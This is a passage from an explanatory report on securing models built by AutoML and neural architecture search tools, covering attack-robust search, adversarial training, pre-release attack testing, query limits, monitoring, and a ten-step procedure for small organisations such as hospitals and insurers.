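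Knowing the patients doesn't help the analyst run a strong evasion attack. Even practitioners with years of machine-learning experience seldom test their models this way, so a duty that relies on a first-time builder to do it would probably produce paperwork but little testing. The analyst also can't examine the architecture if the service keeps it secret, or test the model file if the service won't export it, whereas the toolmaker has both, along with engineers.

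The platform can also spread the cost of security testing across its customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a set of attack tests for tabular models costs €400,000 to build, and a specialist charges €20,000 to test one model. If 2,000 customers each hire the specialist, they spend €40 million in total. If the platform builds the tests once, each customer's share is €200 plus computing time. A general test would miss some weaknesses that a specialist would find, but the saving would remain large even if the tests cost ten times as much.

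It is better to divide responsibility according to what each party can know. The toolmaker should be responsible for attacks that work similarly across customers, for the origin of any pretrained parts, and for telling customers what it has tested. The hospital should be responsible for identifying who might want to deceive the model, which inputs those people control, and what happens to a patient when the ranking is wrong. The hospital should also keep the final decision to deploy, because a platform's test can't establish that a model is safe for a particular emergency department.

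The EU's written agreement could create this division, but the Act doesn't specify what help a toolmaker must give with attack testing. A small hospital may have to accept whatever a much larger company offers. The Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, to publish free model terms for these contracts. If those terms included access for attack testing and a list of pretrained parts, a hospital could ask for both without knowing enough to draft the request itself. The terms would still be voluntary, so the cloud company could refuse them and offer its own.

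## Building security checks into the automated process

A hospital that negotiates access for attack testing still needs someone to do the testing. AutoML software could do much of it, since it already runs the training and the accuracy test. Some other checks need only a person who knows the data. A few require rewriting the search, which almost no customer of a commercial tool could do.

### Checking the data and the parts

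The easiest checks happen before training. A hospital can record where each batch of rows came from, when it arrived and who could edit it. The software can store a digital fingerprint of the file to reveal later changes, but neither step detects rows that were already false when they arrived.

Software can also search for identical records with different labels, such as those created by the false copies that misled pretrained table models. The search is quick and requires no machine-learning knowledge, but someone who knows the patients or the claims must decide which label is right. An attacker could avoid detection by changing the copies slightly.

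The tool can show the publisher and version of each pretrained part and refuse file formats that can run code. That would stop many malicious files, but would not stop an architecture like EVAS, which looks ordinary.

The most useful record may be a list of the columns that outsiders can fill in. An insurance clerk could probably write this list in an afternoon. Anyone who later runs an attack test will need it to tell realistic changes from impossible ones.

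### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

The maker of a tool that searches for a network's structure can change which structures it tends to select. Pang and colleagues tried two changes to DARTS on CIFAR-10, making the cells deeper and replacing skip connections with convolutions, and then repeated their attacks.

| Version of DARTS | Evasion, easy case | Evasion, hard case | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | Membership AUC |
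|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper cells | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| Fewer skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Both | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

Together, the two changes helped against every attack in the table, but evasion still succeeded 82% of the time in the easy case. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs more than before, which gives a buyer a slightly better chance of noticing it. Deeper cells made the network much harder to copy, and removing skip connections made it slightly harder still.

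Poisoning got worse, especially with deeper cells. For a clinic with careless labels and no attackers, the original DARTS might be the safer choice.

A toolmaker can build these preferences into the search. To get deeper cells, Pang and colleagues suggest running five training steps instead of one before each update to the structure, which makes the search slower. To get fewer skip connections, they suggest multiplying the skip connection's score by a number below 1. Suppose the search scores the options for one link at 2 for a skip connection, 1 for a convolution and 0 for pooling. The skip connection has a 67% share and is chosen. Multiplying its score by 0.4 cuts its share to 37%, and the convolution is chosen instead, with 46%. Someone who understands the search code could make either change quickly, but a customer of a code-free service could not.

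### Robustness as a second objective

A search can also attack its candidates and count the result. A common form of the objective is

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{std}}_{\text{val}}(w^{*}(\alpha),\alpha)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{val}}(w^{*}(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*}(\alpha)=\underset{w}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

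As in DARTS, $\alpha$ describes the network's structure and $w$ its weights. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{std}}$ is the loss on ordinary images, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, and $\lambda$ sets how much $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}$ counts. AdvRush instead adds its penalty for sharp curvature, though researchers disagree about whether smoothness makes a network safer.

A fixed $\lambda$ can improve one loss at the expense of the other. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, propose a method called ARNAS that recalculates the balance at every step. If $g_1$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss and $g_2$ that of the weighted adversarial loss, ARNAS picks

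$$\gamma^{*}=\underset{0\le\gamma\le1}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \left\|\gamma g_1+(1-\gamma)g_2\right\|_2^2$$

and steps against the combined gradient. Suppose $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Adding them gives $(1,1)$, and a small step against that lowers the ordinary loss but leaves the adversarial loss where it was. ARNAS would choose $\gamma=0.4$, which gives $(0.2,0.6)$, and a small step against that lowers both.

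ARNAS also allows cells near the input to differ from those near the output. In repeated runs, its best designs kept a few skip connections near the input and none near the output.

The table shows some of Ou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. All the networks had adversarial training, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Network | Origin | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
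|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 85.95% | 58.46% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| DARTS | Searched for accuracy | 85.17% | 58.74% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| DSRNA | Searched for robustness | 80.93% | 54.49% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| AdvRush | Searched for robustness | 85.59% | 59.98% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | Searched for robustness | 90.64% | 81.31% | 50.51% | 16.03% |
| ARNAS | Searched for robustness | 85.92% | 62.45% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

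Under AutoAttack, AdvRush kept 2.5 percentage points more accuracy than DARTS, and ARNAS kept 5.9 points more. Part of ARNAS's lead may come from extra computation, since it uses 1.27 billion operations per image, compared with 0.55 billion for DARTS. DSRNA did worse than DARTS, so a search for robustness doesn't guarantee a robust network.

On harder images, ARNAS's advantage depended on the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ARNAS had 50.00% accuracy under the FGSM attack, compared with 27.82% for WideResNet, a hand-designed network. Under a 20-step PGD attack, WideResNet did better, with 24.83% accuracy compared with 21.49% for ARNAS.

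A toolmaker can manage the amount of computing required. Ou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card. *HERCULES* lists no search time for AdvRush but gives about 0.5 and 4.3 days on one graphics processor for two other methods that extend DARTS. But searches that use very little computing can fail. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) describes one that took less than a day and produced networks with only 6% to 11% accuracy under PGD.

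NERO-Net, the evolutionary search by Valentim and colleagues, leaves adversarial training out of the search and scores each candidate by

$$F_{\beta}=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2A}$$

where $C$ is accuracy on ordinary images and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM. They set $\beta$ to 4. The best candidate had $C=87.49\%$ and $A=33.25\%$, for a score of 0.798. Ten more points of $C$ would have added 0.077 and ten more points of $A$ only 0.027, so ordinary accuracy still counted for more.

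The score could also reward a network that gives almost every image the same label, because such a network can be hard to fool on the few images it gets right. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalised any candidate that put more than 90% of the images in one class. A commercial tool with an automatic robustness score would need similar safeguards.

Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates, normally training each for 10 to 30 minutes, or roughly 67 to 200 hours per run. After adversarial training, NERO-Net's winning network kept 33.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. NSGA-Net, the older network that seeded the search, kept about 40% with an eighth of the parameters. The researchers suspect that the training recipe suited the smaller network better. NERO-Net's network did better than NSGA-Net against attacks that limit the total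 change to an image instead of the change to each colour value.

A toolmaker could skip the search and offer a fixed design. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) presents a network, built from design rules, that beat AdvRush by 1.5 points under AutoAttack with 1.7 times fewer parameters. A fixed design is probably the better option for a company without a research team.

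### Adversarial training after the search

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. At each step, the software alters a batch of images to fool the current weights $\theta$, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[J\left(\theta,\ \operatorname{PGD}(x),\ y\right)\right]$$

Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because every attack step needs its own gradient. A tool could offer it as an on/off setting, but someone with security knowledge would have to choose the size of the changes to the inputs and check the result.

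The defence also costs ordinary accuracy. In Valentim and colleagues' tests, NSGA-Net's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.55% to 84.89%. Its accuracy under the strongest attack in each test rose from zero to about 40%. If a share $a$ of the inputs comes from such attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

$$0.151(1-a)+0.60a<0.045(1-a)+a$$

which requires $a$ to exceed about 21%. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 2.6%. These figures assume an attacker who can alter every pixel and knows the whole model. A hospital whose scans nobody wants to falsify should probably leave adversarial training off.

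The results of adversarial training also vary between networks found by automated search. Pang and colleagues found that, after this training, DARTS networks were about as accurate and as hard to fool as hand-designed ones, while networks from DrNAS, a related method, did worse on both measures. Adversarial training defends against inputs altered to fool a model, so a user can't rely on it to remove a backdoor or keep training records private. A tool should compare the model's performance before and after adversarial training, since it once left a network for tabular data with a score of zero.

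#### How much the architecture still matters

In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built NAS-RobBench-201 by applying adversarial training to all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, the small search space whose undefended networks Jung and colleagues had attacked. Training on three datasets from three random starting points took about 107,000 processor hours, or 12 years on a single graphics processor.

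Architecture still made a large difference on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%. That range probably refers to changes of up to 3/255, because the architecture with the best average result had 69.8% accuracy at that limit and 53.7% at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 48.2%.

A good architecture was easy to find, though. When every candidate was adversarially trained, a simple search that selected only for ordinary accuracy reached 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The same search reached 48.1% when it selected for PGD accuracy, only 0.3 points more, and random search reached about 47%.

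A network's robustness without adversarial training was a poor guide to its robustness with it. Wu and colleagues compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.38 for PGD accuracy at 8/255, probably because most undefended networks score close to zero under PGD. Ordinary accuracy without adversarial training was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.97.

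A tool that will apply adversarial training anyway can therefore reasonably search for ordinary accuracy first. But the evidence covers only one small search space, and Wu and colleagues found that the rankings agreed less among the best networks. Their ten most robust designs used convolutions on most links but usually kept a skip connection on one, so banning skip connections could exclude good designs.

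### An attack test before release

An AutoML tool could refuse to deploy a model until it passes an attack test. The choice of attack matters most. In Ou and colleagues' comparison of 11 networks, ABanditNAS-10 was the most accurate under FGSM and its result under 20-step PGD looked normal, but it came last under AutoAttack. A tool that tested only with FGSM would have recommended the network that was easiest to fool.

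The test should combine several attacks, run each until extra steps stop improving its results, and count the model as fooled on a record if any attack succeeds. At least one attack should use only the model's outputs, in case its gradients are misleading. Ou and colleagues also built altered images on one network and tried them on another, a method that doesn't need the target's gradients. For tabular data, the test should change only the columns outsiders control and keep each record valid.

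A small test is weak evidence that a model is secure. If the attacks fail on all $n$ randomly chosen records, their true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 records and 0.3% for 1,000. This limit applies only to the attacks tested.

Once a specialist has built the test, each run takes mainly computing time, and the user needs little skill to start it. Setting the pass mark takes more judgement. An insurer might accept a 20% attack success rate on claims of €200 but not on claims of €50,000. If a hosted service doesn't let customers export their models, the provider is best placed to run the test.

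### Query limits and monitoring

Query limits cost a provider little and need no effort from the customer. At 100 queries per account per day, the 8,000 queries in Pang and colleagues' copying test would take 80 days, although an attacker would still be able to copy a simple loan formula with 28 columns in one day. An attacker with 20 accounts could make the 8,000 queries in only four days, so limits work best when the provider also checks who opens accounts.

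The service can return a label without a probability when users don't need one. In the TabPFN tests, this reduced a membership attack to little better than guessing. Withholding probabilities is a poor default for triage, where staff may need them to rank patients.

Monitoring takes more work because the model's alarms don't show what it missed. Suppose the insurer in the earlier fraud example handles 10,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and missed frauds rise from 10 to about 39 when some fraudsters adapt. If investigators check 1,000 unflagged claims at random, they would find about one missed fraud before the change and four after it. One sample is weak evidence, but repeated samples would show the rise. The software can draw the samples, and investigators need no machine-learning training to check them.

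The corrected labels should go into the next training run. The tool should then repeat the attack test and keep the previous model in case the new one fails.

### Defaults, warnings and specialist review

It is unclear which current AutoML products apply these safeguards by default. DataRobot advertised monitoring in 2021, but the 2025 comparison of eight open-source tools still listed a lack of protection against attacks among their problems. A customer should ask for attack test results and, if the supplier cannot provide any, assume that no test took place.

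There is also little evidence about whether non-experts understand security warnings or act on them. The interviews with AutoML users didn't test this. The closest result is discouraging. Computer science students who had been warned about backdoors and were looking for them, but had no reliable way to check, missed most backdoors and suspected many clean networks. Tools should probably make the safe choice automatically and ask users only questions they can answer, such as whether a claimant can edit a certain column.

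Those answers can also trigger a specialist review before deployment. The tool could require one if outsiders gain from a wrong output and control part of the input, or if an error could seriously hurt someone before an independent check catches it. Under this rule, a specialist would review the fraud model and the emergency triage model, but an internal sales forecast could be deployed without review. A manager in a hurry might give whichever answers avoid the review, so a second person should sign them.

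### A minimum procedure

A small organisation could follow these steps with an existing tool:

1. Write down what the model will decide, who could gain from a wrong answer, who could be hurt, and who will check the result. Call a specialist now if the review rule applies.
2. Record the source of every batch of data and who could edit it. Resolve identical records with conflicting labels.
3. Mark the columns that outsiders can fill in. Remove any that won't be available or won't mean the same thing when the model is in use, such as the timestamp in the ransomware data.
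4. Ask the supplier which pretrained parts the model uses, who published them, and which attacks the supplier has tested.
5. Keep back recent records, from another site if possible, that neither the tool nor an AI agent can see. Use them for one final accuracy test.
6. Get an attack test for any model that outsiders have a reason to fool.
7. Give the model and any agent access only to the files they need. Limit queries, and hide probabilities that users don't need.
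8. Run the model alongside the existing process for a trial period, and name someone who can switch it off.
9. Check a random sample of its decisions every month, including the cases it did not flag.
10. Start again if the purpose, the source of the data or the type of model changes.

People who know the work can do most of these steps, with some help from the supplier on the settings in step 7. The attack test in step 6 needs a specialist to choose the attacks, set realistic limits on the changes they make and interpret the result, unless the platform already includes a suitable test. A specialist should also decide whether to use adversarial training, inspect pretrained parts from unfamiliar publishers, review code written by an agent, and investigate any suspected attack. An organisation that can't get this help should not let the model approve payments or rank patients by itself.
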